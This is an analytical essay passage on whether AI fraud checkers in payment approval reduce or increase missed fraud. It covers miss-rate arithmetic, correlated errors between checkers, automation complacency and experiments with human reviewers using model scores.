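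This is reasonable when a check costs more than the loss it is expected to prevent. In the earlier invented example, 10 of 10,000 monthly payments are fraudulent. If each is for $40,000, the expected loss per payment is $40, so a $20 check that always exposes fraud is worth making. The software then flags 60 payments, including 7 of the frauds. Of the 9,940 others, 3 are fraudulent, so the expected loss on each is about $12. The $20 check now costs more than it saves on these unflagged payments, and an approver who stops making it isn't being careless.

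But this holds only for an average payment. If the invoice is for $400,000 and the risk is the same, the expected loss is about $120, so the check is still worth making. The check is probably also worth making when the supplier has just changed its bank account, because fraud is more likely. Relying on the green mark becomes a fault when it leads people to skip these checks too.

Some of the experiments suggest that people relied on automated aids more than they should have. Skitka's students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, although the true figure was 94%. They still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, even with accurate gauges on the same screen. It's hard to call that rational when checking took a glance, although the students also had little to lose by being wrong.

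*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* reports more mixed evidence. It calculates how often people in a flight simulation should look at the automated task and compares this with data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they should have. But their monitoring improved over time, whereas growing complacency would have made it worse.

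The objection is right that checking less isn't always a failing, but it doesn't support the assumption that approvers will check as before. Even if they check less for good reasons, they will stop less fraud when the model is wrong or out of service. An amount of checking that is reasonable for the approver may also be too little for the organisation, since the approver spends the ten minutes on the phone and the city loses the $40,000. To judge how much checking is enough, both would need to know how much fraud the model misses, which neither can know for certain.

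## The case that it depends on the arrangement, with the arithmetic

An AI checker may catch frauds that approvers would have missed, but it may also lead them to check less. The third view is that an extra check helps only if it catches more fraud than it causes the existing checks to miss. Whether it does depends on how the organisation arranges the work.

This argument is older than AI checkers. After the attacks of September 2001, experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure. Don Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) summarises Sagan's three reasons: the new guards may fail for the same reason as the old ones, each guard may leave the work to the others, and people who feel safer may take more risks. All three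 could happen in accounts payable. The approvers and the model may accept the same forged email, the approvers may leave the checking to the model, and the finance director may let larger payments through on one signature because the software is there.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) formalises this idea with two quantities. The marginal value of AI advice is how much a person could gain from it, beyond what they already know, if they used it perfectly. The behavioural penalty is how much they lose by using it imperfectly. The advice makes decisions worse when the penalty exceeds the marginal value. This is nearly true by definition, so the useful question is how large each one is. For payments, simple multiplication gives a rough idea.

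### The combined miss rate

Let h1 be the probability that the first approver catches a fraudulent request, and h2 the probability that the second does. Either of them can stop the payment. Suppose also that their misses are independent, meaning that a fraud the first approver misses is no harder than average for the second. The share of fraud that gets past both is then

(1 − h1) × (1 − h2)

Now add an AI checker that flags a share a of frauds, and suppose that people heed a share r of those flags by stopping the payment. The checker stops a × r of the fraud, so the miss rate becomes

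(1 − h1) × (1 − h2) × (1 − ar)

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses the same a-times-r structure to simulate checks on US food benefits. The simulated AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they look at, so 64% of detectable errors are fixed. The AI can't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file shows it. The simulation takes caseworkers' errors from past records, so it doesn't model caseworkers becoming less careful because an AI is also checking.

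In payment approval, h1 and h2 may well fall. The figures in this table are illustrative, and in each row the approvers are equally careful.

| Arrangement | Each approver catches | Heeded flags stop (ar) | Fraud missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two approvers, no AI | 50% | none | 25% |
| AI added, approvers as careful as before | 50% | 60% | 10% |
| AI added, approvers slacken | 30% | 60% | 19.6% |
| AI added, approvers slacken and heed 70% of flags | 30% | 42% | 28.4% |
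| AI replaces one approver | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| AI replaces one approver, the other slackens | 30% | 60% | 28% |

In the third row, the workflow still misses less fraud than it did without the AI, but if the model went out of service, the two approvers alone would miss 49%, almost twice as much as before. In the fourth row, the approvers also ignore three flags in ten, and the workflow misses more fraud than it did without the AI.

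If an AI checker replaces an approver instead of being added as an extra check, a smaller drop in human vigilance is enough to cancel the benefit. The miss rate falls from 25% to 20% if the remaining person stays as careful, but rises to 28% if that person's catch rate drops to 30%. Removing an approver also weakens protection against dishonest insiders, which the formula leaves out.

The break-even point comes from setting the miss rate with the AI equal to the miss rate without it. Writing h1′ and h2′ for the approvers' catch rates after the AI arrives, adding the checker reduces missed fraud only if

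ar > 1 − [(1 − h1) × (1 − h2)] / [(1 − h1′) × (1 − h2′)]

If approvers slacken from 50% to 30%, heeded flags must stop 1 − 0.25/0.49, or about 49%, of all fraud to make up for the lost effort. The break-even is about 31% if approvers slacken only to 40%, and about 61% if they slacken to 20%. In the 20% case, a model that flags 60% of fraud makes things slightly worse even when people obey every flag. If approvers stop checking altogether, the model has to stop 75% by itself, which is what the two people used to stop between them.

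### How far effort might fall

Sagan's argument about guards shares a weakness with the table above, because its result depends on an assumed loss of effort. In one of his models, a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. A force of two is then 84% effective, a force of three slightly less, and a force of six useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that this result depends on subtracting a fixed amount for each extra guard. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the third guard raises the total from about 87% to about 90%. Bunn thought multiplying was more plausible, but noted that nobody had published data on the size of the effect and recommended measuring it in mock attacks.

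Economic theory gives some idea of how much people reduce their checking when another checker is added. In Cheng's *Redundancy and Reliability* (2005), each member of a team weighs the effort of checking against a punishment that everyone receives if an error gets through. Adding a member always makes the others check less, because each check is less likely to matter. Total failures fall only if a 1% cut in a person's miss rate raises the effort needed for the next small improvement by more than 1%. People for whom the required effort rises that steeply don't check much less when somebody joins them. The same condition applies if the new member is a machine that never tires.

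In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) considers a person who checks an AI's drafts and minimises the total cost of checking and missed errors. The chance of finding an error rises with time spent looking, but each further minute adds less than the one before. Lijo finds, surprisingly, that as the AI improves, the person spends less time checking and the same number of errors get through. Once the AI is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile, further improvements do reduce errors.

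In the invented organisation from earlier, 10 of 10,000 monthly payments are fraudulent and the software flags 7 of them. Suppose that one approver checks every payment and needs five minutes on average to find the sign of a fraud, that each fraud costs $40,000, and that staff time costs $1 a minute. By the same formula, the approver should spend about 10 minutes on each payment before the software arrives and about 4 minutes on each unflagged payment afterwards. The approver's own catch rate falls from about 87% to 59%. If people stop all the flagged frauds, about 1.2 frauds a month get through both before and after, so the software saves a good deal of time but does not improve security.

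The cancellation is exact only in a special case. Lijo's assumption about searching falls exactly on Cheng's dividing line, and Lijo found that the result drifts when the chance of finding an error follows a different curve. The cancellation also requires an approver who knows the true risk and cares about the organisation's loss as much as the organisation does. An approver who thinks the model is better than it is will check too little even by this standard. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer rather than a person. When its prompt gave a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in a brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

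The loss of effort can also be small. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid people to judge whether statements were true or false. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this did little damage to their judgment. They were more accurate with the AI's assessment than without it. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to people. Showing people the AI's assessment on those cases added almost nothing.

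That result is encouraging for designs that split the work between software and people instead of having both check everything. But nobody wrote the statements to fool that AI, and fraud is far rarer among payments than false statements are in a fact-checking task.

### When everyone misses the same fraud

The arithmetic so far has treated misses as independent, which is too generous because some frauds are harder than others for everyone to catch. Suppose half of the fraudulent requests are crude, such as a badly spelled email from an unknown address, and half are tailored, such as a request from the salt company's real mailbox for an amount the city owes. Each person catches 80% of the crude frauds and 20% of the tailored ones, which still averages 50%. The AI catches 95% of the crude frauds and 10% of the tailored ones, and people heed every flag. The less careful approvers in the last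 row catch 60% and 10%.

| Fraud missed by | Crude | Tailored | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 4% | 64% | 34% |
| Two people and the AI | 0.2% | 57.6% | 28.9% |
| Two less careful people and the AI | 0.8% | 72.9% | 36.9% |

Two people now miss 34% of fraud instead of 25%, although neither has become worse. Their misses are correlated, so the second approver misses 68% of the frauds that get past the first, instead of 50%. Engineers who estimate human error have long had to allow for such correlation. Yang and Park, in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, describe a method that grades how much one person's error depends on an earlier error, using five levels from zero to complete.

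*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of work on backup software, gives a formula that accounts exactly for the nine extra points. When two equally good checkers work without contact, the rate at which both miss a fraud equals the square of their average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate (a measure of how much it differs between cases). Here the average is 0.5, and the miss rates of 0.2 and 0.8 each lie 0.3 away from it, so the total is 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Keeping the two approvers apart doesn't remove the extra 0.09, because it arises from some frauds being harder to catch than others.

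John Knight and Nancy Leveson found the same pattern in software when they had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than if their failures had been independent. Even so, Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three versions deciding by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Correlated misses therefore reduce the expected benefit of an extra checker but don't eliminate it.

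The AI in the example catches 52.5% of fraud overall, slightly more than either person does. If its misses were independent of theirs, adding it would cut missed fraud from 34% to about 16%. It only cuts missed fraud to 28.9%, because nearly all the frauds it is good at catching are ones the people would have stopped anyway. A model that catches only 30% of crude frauds but 50% of tailored ones averages just 40%, so it would lose to the first model in most sales demonstrations. But adding it to the two careful approvers brings missed fraud down to 17.4%, and even with the less careful pair the figure is about 26%. A city that chose between these two models on average accuracy would therefore buy the one that lets more fraud through when combined with its approvers.

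Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give a similar example for breast X-ray software. Using invented but realistic figures, they calculate that the reader and the software together miss 18.9% of cancers. If the software missed a tenth as many of the easy cancers, which are 90% of the total, that figure would fall only to 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult 10% would lower it to 17.1%.

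Shared misses also mean that a smaller drop in effort can make the workflow worse than having no AI. The less careful approvers in the second table still catch 35% of fraud on average, more than the 30% in the first table, yet their workflow does worse than having no AI. The slacker pair in the first table, who also heeded every flag, did better than having no AI. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, found a similar pattern when simulating Sagan's guards. Shirking by itself made the extra guards inefficient, but security got worse only when there was also a common cause of failure. That cause was terrorists infiltrating the guard force, so the parallel with a forged invoice is loose.

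An AI checker is more likely to catch what people miss if it has different information. Amin and colleagues assume that people don't allow for the overlap between the AI's information and their own. An approver might see a familiar supplier, a normal amount and a green mark, and count three reassuring facts, even though the AI gave the green mark because of the supplier and the amount. In the paper's model, people who make this mistake still benefit from AI advice if the overlap is low. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse than they would be without it. At high overlap, it is always better to let either the person or the AI decide alone. This is a good argument for using the bank's data on the receiving account rather than an AI that reads the same invoice as the approvers.

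People and models can also lose their independence by seeing each other's answers, since models may defer to people as well as people to models. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a trial of doctors working with a language model. In 58 sampled cases, the model gave all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but 3% when it answered first. A language model that reads "known supplier, fine to pay" in the first approver's comments might be swayed in the same way.

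A second model is also not an easy substitute for a second person. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), on AI code review, notes that the combined miss rate of two correlated checkers approaches that of one checker alone. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), three AI reviewers of a scientific paper together raised 3.1 distinct issues, compared with 11.5 for three human reviewers. Using models that differ from one another, as Jagtiani and colleagues advise, should help somewhat. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that mixing model families made errors less correlated but did not remove the shared blind spot.

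### Four quantities to measure

Whether a particular arrangement helps depends on four quantities: how much less effort people make, how many flags they heed, how many misses the checkers share, and how much fraudsters adapt.

The two approvers may not lose the same amount of effort. In *Redundant systems influences on performance*, Conte and Jacobs (1997) found in an error-checking task that backup checks can strengthen or obscure a person's sense of accountability, depending on the state of the backup system. So h1 and h2 have to be measured separately, and experiments with fraud reviewers and second checkers give some idea of how much they may change.

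The share of flags that people heed seems easier to measure because the software can log what happened after each flag, though the log won't record every way around one. Norman adds a fourth reason to Sagan's three, which is that the most dedicated workers defeat security measures that stop them from doing their jobs. A clerk with an unpaid supplier on the phone might split an invoice into two smaller payments that don't trigger the model, and false alarms probably make this worse.

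Shared misses are the quantity organisations are least likely to have measured. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals record a doctor's unaided decision, run the model on the same case and count how often both are wrong. In their worked example, the doctor is wrong in 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but the hospital observes 1.5%, about twice as many. An organisation with 10 frauds a month would need more than eight years to collect 1,000 of them.

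Instead, it could send both approvers and the model the same invented fraudulent requests. People probably miss a much larger share of frauds than these doctors miss of diagnoses, so a couple of hundred requests would probably be enough to tell a joint miss rate of 34% from one of 25%. But the requests would cover only the kinds of fraud the testers had thought of.

If fraudsters learn what the model catches and tailored frauds rise from half of all attempts to 80%, the two careful approvers and the AI in the second table miss 46.1% of fraud. That is well above the 34% the two people missed before the AI arrived, even though nobody has become less careful. But the miss rate is a poor guide to losses here because it is a share of attempts. Suppose that, out of 100 attempts, the fraudsters give up on the 50 crude ones and send the same 50 tailored ones as before. The miss rate rises from 28.9%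 to 57.6%, but about 29 frauds succeed in both cases.

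## Do fraud reviewers do better or worse when they see a model's score?

The arithmetic depends heavily on how people's own checking changes once a model is involved. The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from two experiments in which the same three professional fraud reviewers judged real purchases from the same online shop, with and without the model's score. The reviewers were less accurate with the score in the first experiment and more accurate with it in the second.

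### Two experiments at one shop

The shop's model scores every purchase from 0 to 1,000 for fraud risk. Software approves purchases that score below 500 (82%) and rejects those above 617 (3%). Reviewers handle the purchases in between, plus some that the shop's own rules flag. They check details such as the delivery address, the location of the buyer's device and the card's history, then decide whether to approve the purchase.

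In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), the reviewers judged 200 purchases without the score and then 200 others with it. About half were fraudulent, far more than the reviewers would normally see. The experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) was closer to the reviewers' real work. It used 500 purchases per stage, and about 15% were fraudulent, which matches the true rate among the cases that reviewers handle. The reviewers could also escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, as they can in their normal job. In the table, a false alarm is a legitimate purchase that a reviewer declined.

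| | 2021, no score | 2021, with score | 2022, no score | 2022, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 51% | 76.6% | 82.2% |
| Fraud caught | 36% | 25% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| False alarms | 16% | 20% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Escalated | no such option | no such option | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Average time | 59.5 seconds | 44.6 seconds | 79.2 seconds | 51.3 seconds |

The reviewers who saw the score in 2021 did barely better than random guessing, which would have been right 50% of the time because half the cases were fraudulent. Reviewers also agreed with one another less often with the score (63% of the time) than without it (77%) on the purchases that all three reviewed, although this shared set was small.

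If the score made no difference, an accuracy gap as large as the one in 2021 would turn up by chance about 8% of the time. Jesus and colleagues used a cut-off of 10%, so they counted the drop as significant, but many researchers use 5%. The changes in fraud caught and in false alarms weren't significant even at 10%. The evidence for the accuracy gain in 2022 was somewhat stronger, because a gap that large would turn up by chance only 3% of the time.

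### Why accuracy fell once and rose once

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the difference to the experiments' design, including the fraud rate. Reviewers used to approving most purchases will do badly when half are fraudulent, and in 2021 they approved roughly three-quarters of all purchases.

That explains why accuracy was lower throughout the 2021 experiment, but not why the score reduced it. Suppose that the reviewers had caught the same share of frauds and approved the same share of legitimate purchases in a sample with 15% fraud. Their accuracy without the score would have been

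0.15 × 35.9% + 0.85 × 84.3% = 77%

and the same sum gives 72% with the score. The first figure is almost exactly what the reviewers achieved without the score in 2022. The two experiments therefore agree fairly well about unaided accuracy and disagree about what the score did to it.

The option to escalate doesn't explain the reversal either. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted every escalated purchase as correctly decided, assuming the senior colleague would get it right. Reviewers escalated most in the stage without the score, so this assumption should have helped that stage most and made the score look worse.

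Chance may explain much of the difference. The 2021 percentages correspond to 33 of 92 frauds caught without the score and 26 of 104 with it. If the reviewers had caught 11 more frauds with the score, the two catch rates would have been almost equal. They may also have used the score differently because the sample didn't look like their normal work. The 2022 experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and more realistic, but it shares a weakness with the earlier one.

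In both experiments, the reviewers worked first without the score and then with it, so any effect of practice, boredom or a growing sense of how common fraud was would look like an effect of the score. In 2022 the reviewers approved 72% of purchases in the first stage, 81% once they had the score, and 86% in the last stage, when the screen also showed them useless information. Changes in the reviewers over time probably caused some of that rise and may have caused some of the fall in false alarms. With only three reviewers, Amarasinghe and colleagues could not compare a group that saw the score with one that didn't. They instead assigned purchases at random, which accounts for differences between purchases but not for changes in the reviewers.

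### What a mistake costs

Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed fraud and a wrongly declined customer, and to a $20 purchase and a $2,000 one. Amarasinghe and colleagues corrected for this by using percent dollar regret, which is the revenue the shop lost through mistakes as a percentage of what it could have earned with perfect decisions.

They valued a legitimate $100 purchase at $400 to the shop, with $100 from the sale and $300 from expected later purchases. Wrongly declining it costs $80 on average, because there is a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale and a 10% chance of losing the $300. They counted approving a fraudulent purchase of the same size as a $300 loss, since the shop loses the goods, pays a surcharge, and may attract more fraud or penalties from card processors. Approving a fraudulent purchase is therefore nearly four times as costly as wrongly declining a legitimate one.

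The score made little difference to regret, which fell from 9.5% to 8.9%, a change well within the range of chance. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy had come from approving more legitimate purchases, and declining a legitimate purchase costs less than approving a fraudulent one. The weights are partly guesses, based on the shop's data and conversations with the reviewers, but Amarasinghe and colleagues tried a range of others and found no significant difference with any.

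The imbalance is probably larger for a payment team, because a needless callback does so little harm. If a score mainly keeps people from suspecting legitimate payments, it is less useful to the city than to the shop.

### Explanations and confidence

Many vendors offer an explanation alongside the score, and both experiments tested such explanations. The screen listed the six features that most affected the score, with those pointing towards fraud in red and those pointing away from it in green. Three standard methods produced the lists. In the 2021 experiment, accuracy with explanations was between 57% and 60%. This was slightly higher than with the score alone, though not significantly, and slightly lower than with neither score nor explanation.

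The 2022 experiment added control stages, in which the list contained features picked at random or true but irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of the buyer's internet address. If reviewers do as well with these as with real explanations, the content of the real explanations isn't helping.

Regret was between 9.7% and 11.6% with real explanations, compared with 8.9% with the score alone, 9.0% with random features and 9.7% with irrelevant ones. Reviewers caught 38% to 41% of fraud with real explanations and 49% with the score alone. Neither the difference in regret nor the difference in fraud caught was significant, but real explanations slowed reviewers from 51 seconds per purchase to between 58 and 67.

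Reviewers were also more confident when they had the score, and more so with an explanation. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions without the score, 24% with it, and between 27% and 36% with a real explanation. They were sure most often with LIME, an explanation method that had both the highest accuracy in the experiment (83.2%) and the highest regret. A manager who chose a tool based on reviewers' confidence or accuracy would have picked the one with the worst financial result, although the dollar differences could be due to chance.

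The reviewers rated the information much lower when the explanations were random or irrelevant, but their decisions hardly changed. In interviews afterwards, one said that nonsensical explanations could simply be ignored, and another had carefully checked the explanations against the data. The reviewers wanted explanations that were easy to verify and came with a record of their past accuracy. Neither experiment tested explanations of this kind.

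### Effort under better and worse advice

The shop used one model throughout, so we can't learn from its reviewers whether people work less hard as a model improves. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters. Each decided which of 44 job applicants were good enough at maths to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had measured people's maths skills, so each decision had a right answer. Some recruiters worked alone. The others had advice from one of three AIs, which were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. These recruiters were told how accurate their AI was and practised with it first.

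Recruiters were right 72% of the time working alone, about 75% with the weaker AI and about 74% with the stronger one. The gap between the two AIs is small enough that it would arise by chance about half the time, though people often cite this experiment as proof that good AI makes workers perform worse. On a second measure, which also took account of how confident the recruiters were, they did better with the weaker AI, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

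The evidence on effort is stronger. Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application, and those with the weaker AI spent about 10 seconds more. Recruiters with the stronger AI spent almost as long as those without AI. So the weaker AI seems to have made people work harder, and the stronger AI did not measurably reduce their effort. The paper's title suggests a more alarming result. For payment approval, the comparison with no AI is the one that matters, because an organisation wants to know whether its approvers will check less once they have AI.

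Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, also points out that the instructions described the stronger AI more favourably as well as stating a higher accuracy for it, so the wording may have caused the difference. The stronger AI would also have been right 85% of the time by itself, about 11 percentage points more often than when recruiters used it. Collins concludes that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. That makes sense for guessing maths scores from a CV, but it is riskier for payments, where someone may be trying to find out what the model misses and an approver can phone to check.

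People often reduce the accuracy of a good model. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Compared with the better of the two, the combination did better when that was the person and worse when it was the AI. In one experiment, the AI classified 73% of hotel reviews correctly as real or fake, people managed 55%, and people with the AI's help got 69%. When the same set-up was used with photographs of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. They found no significant benefit from showing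 explanations or the AI's confidence, much as in the fraud experiments.

These averages are mostly of historical interest because the models in those experiments were much weaker than today's. As models improve, more tasks will probably resemble the hotel-review task. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compared seven language models with human advisers on investment proposals. The models never endorsed a high-risk, fraudulent proposal, whereas people endorsed 13% to 14% of them. But the models also endorsed only 44% of the low-risk proposals, compared with 78% for people. Some of the models' advantage may come from greater caution, which would cause false alarms in payment approval.

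In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested people on the questions where a small language model was least confident, which is close to the fraud reviewers' situation. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, with reasons, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. They improved by 17 percentage points on questions the model got right and by 5 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it got wrong. They improved mostly by adopting the model's correct answers, without becoming much better at catching its mistakes.

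That would be a poor second check, because the reviewer would miss nearly everything the model misses. Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into parts and giving people the parts where the model's confidence was lowest. This helped with several kinds of question but not at all with detecting deception, perhaps because deception is hard to see in any one part. The participants were recruited from an online platform and had no special training, so professional reviewers might do better.

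### Auditors and other finance staff

None of these experiments tested people who approve supplier payments. Auditors are closer, since they look for fraud in company accounts. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) describes an experiment in which many auditors ignored a warning they should have followed up. The 173 audit practitioners read about a data test that had found a red flag in a company's sales figures. When the scenario said they had developed the test themselves, 54% said more work was needed and took it to their boss or the company's management, compared with 26% when it said they had inherited the test from somebody else. A memo on how the inherited test had been developed raised the share to 34%.

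The red flag was the same each time, so the difference came from how the auditors felt about the test. The result is relevant to one quantity in the arithmetic, the share of flags that people heed. Approvers almost never build the AI checker they use, so they are in the same position as the 26%. The memo takes little effort and is worth copying, though it closed less than a third of the gap. The test in the experiment wasn't necessarily AI. Saying what you would do in a scenario is also easier than confronting a real client, so real follow-up rates might be even lower.

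Some auditors also discount good advice because it comes from AI. In an experiment that the Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes, auditors judged an aggressive assumption in a company's valuation. A specialist told all of them that it was aggressive, and the researchers varied only how much the specialist had relied on AI. Auditors who had just written about their weakest skills, which were often digital ones, tended to discount the AI-supported advice. The Gies College of Business (2026) calls this a defensive reaction to a threat to their sense of competence. Payment approvers might react the same way if their organisation introduces an AI checker by telling them that their skills are out of date.

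By contrast, the Wisconsin School of Business reports that financial managers at companies that use AI moved nearly 20% closer to an auditor's recommendation when the evidence came from an AI system instead of a person. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) found a similar effect in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, where they gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected scores were 22% further from the right one if the original was labelled as AI-generated. A harsh score is a bit like a false alarm, so people may sometimes trust a false alarm too much because a machine raised it.

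The task most like routine invoice work is in *Bias in the Loop*, the earlier experiment in which people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. Participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company emissions reports against the tables in those reports. A clerk does almost the same job when checking the amount and account number that software has read from an invoice.

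Bank staff can do better than the recruiters did. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment at a German savings bank where bankers had the final say over an AI's investment advice. The bankers changed the advice considerably without lowering its average quality. But they were judging personal loans as investments, with no forged documents to catch.

### Speed, false alarms and missed fraud

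Fraud reviewers worked faster in both experiments when they saw the model's score. In the 2022 experiment, the average time per purchase fell from 79 seconds to 51, but most of that saving came from escalating fewer purchases. The times include an assumed 10 minutes for each escalation, which adds about 35 seconds to the average without the score (5.9% of 600) and about 13 seconds with it. The reviewers' own time fell only from about 44 seconds to about 38.

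The score cut escalations by more than 60%. At the shop, escalating an order usually meant that a senior colleague did more research or contacted the customer, so it was the equivalent of a callback. The share of fraud caught held steady, so the shop may have lost nothing. In payment approval, though, a score that made approvers this much less likely to phone the supplier could be expensive.

The effect on false alarms is less certain. They fell by about a third in the larger experiment and rose slightly in the smaller one, where the rise could easily be chance. A score probably helps reviewers decline fewer legitimate customers, at least when they decline as many as these three did. Published figures from working fraud teams would help answer the question, but there are few. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, had to assume that its human reviewers wrongly refuse 3% of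 legitimate payments, whereas the shop's reviewers declined between 12% and 20%.

Neither experiment gives any sign that the score helped reviewers catch more fraud. The 2022 experiment was also too small to show that the score did no harm. Its 500 purchases contained only about 75 frauds, so the change from 48.6% to 49.3% amounts to half of one fraud, and a real change of about 15 percentage points in either direction could have gone unnoticed. The result therefore can't rule out even the smallest drop in vigilance considered in the earlier arithmetic, from 50% to 40%.

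Most of the authors in 2021 and four of the nine in 2022 worked for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. That is less worrying than usual because the results would do little to help sell its products. A bigger limitation is that the reviewers saw mostly purchases that the model was unsure about. They knew that each one needed a decision from a person, and they learned little more from a score in the middle of the range. A green mark is a much clearer signal that a payment is fine, and these experiments did not test what approvers miss after seeing one.

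## Does a second approver still check when someone or something has checked first?

The shop's fraud reviewers mostly decided on their own. In payment approval, the second approver usually knows that a colleague has already approved the payment, and may also see that software did not flag it. Knowing this could change how carefully they check.

In April 2024, a Citigroup employee meant to credit a customer's account with $280 but instead credited it with $81 trillion. A second official, whose job was to check the transaction, let it through for processing the next morning. A third employee caught the mistake 90 minutes after the credit posted, when they noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, according to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025). The bank reversed the credit several hours later.

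In mid-March, the bank's screening for possible sanctions violations stopped four payments, totalling $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they stayed stuck in its system. Its technology team told the payments employee to enter them by hand on a back-up screen that staff rarely used. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee should have deleted but didn't.

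This was an error, not a fraud, and no money left the bank. Citigroup described it as an inputting error between two of its own ledger accounts (Estrada, 2025, *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*). The bank also said a payment of this size "could not actually have been executed" (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*).

None of these reports explains why the second official missed the error. We also can't estimate from this case how often second checks fail, because mistakes that the second person catches don't make the news. But it shows that two people can pass a number that almost anyone would recognise as absurd if they read it. The employee who caught it was looking at account balances, which is different information from what the payment screen showed.

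### Less effort on a shared task

Social loafing is the tendency to work less hard on a shared task. Drawing on a 1993 review, *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek et al., 2023) reports that people loaf more when nobody can judge their individual contribution, when the task seems unimportant, when a colleague is doing well, and when their own work duplicates someone else's. A second signature on a routine invoice meets most of these conditions. The log records who clicked "approve", but not how carefully they checked.

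Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested whether people check automation less when they share the task with a partner. In a simulated chemical plant, 36 people, nearly all students, monitored software that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers while they also did mental arithmetic and exchanged coolant. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to open two readings. The software made 144 diagnoses, all correct. People who monitored it alone fully checked 112 on average, compared with 85 for people who shared the monitoring with a partner. Over the 48 minutes, checking increased slightly among people working alone and decreased slightly among those with partners.

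Between them, the partners in a pair checked 125 of the 144 diagnoses, which was not significantly more than the 112 that one person checked alone. With so few pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage. If both partners had checked as much as people working alone did, and had chosen independently which diagnoses to check, they would have covered about 137. On these figures, social loafing removed about half the benefit of having a second person.

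In two further experiments, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek had people monitor software that sometimes failed. Those who shared the monitoring and expected to be judged only as a team found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with their results combined, these pairs did no better than one person. People who shared the monitoring but expected individual feedback afterward did about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than a single person.

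By the earlier miss-rate formula, the 25% drop would cancel the benefit of a second approver only if one person working alone catches at least 89% of problems. If an approver working alone catches 50% of frauds, two approvers who each do a quarter worse catch 37.5% individually and about 61% together, assuming their misses are independent. That is still better than one approver, but well below the 75% that two careful approvers would catch.

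Individual feedback would be harder to give in payment approval than in the experiments. Cymek knew which failures each participant had missed, but an organisation usually doesn't know which approved payments were fraudulent.

### When the second checker sees the first result

Partners in the 2016 experiment worked at the same time and didn't learn what the other had found. Approvers usually work one after the other. *Lean back or lean in?* summarises a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products in turn. When the second checker saw that the first was making almost no errors, they checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole job alone.

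This fits Cheng's model, in which people check less when each check is less likely to matter. An approver whose colleague seems never to make a mistake has little reason to spend ten minutes on each invoice.

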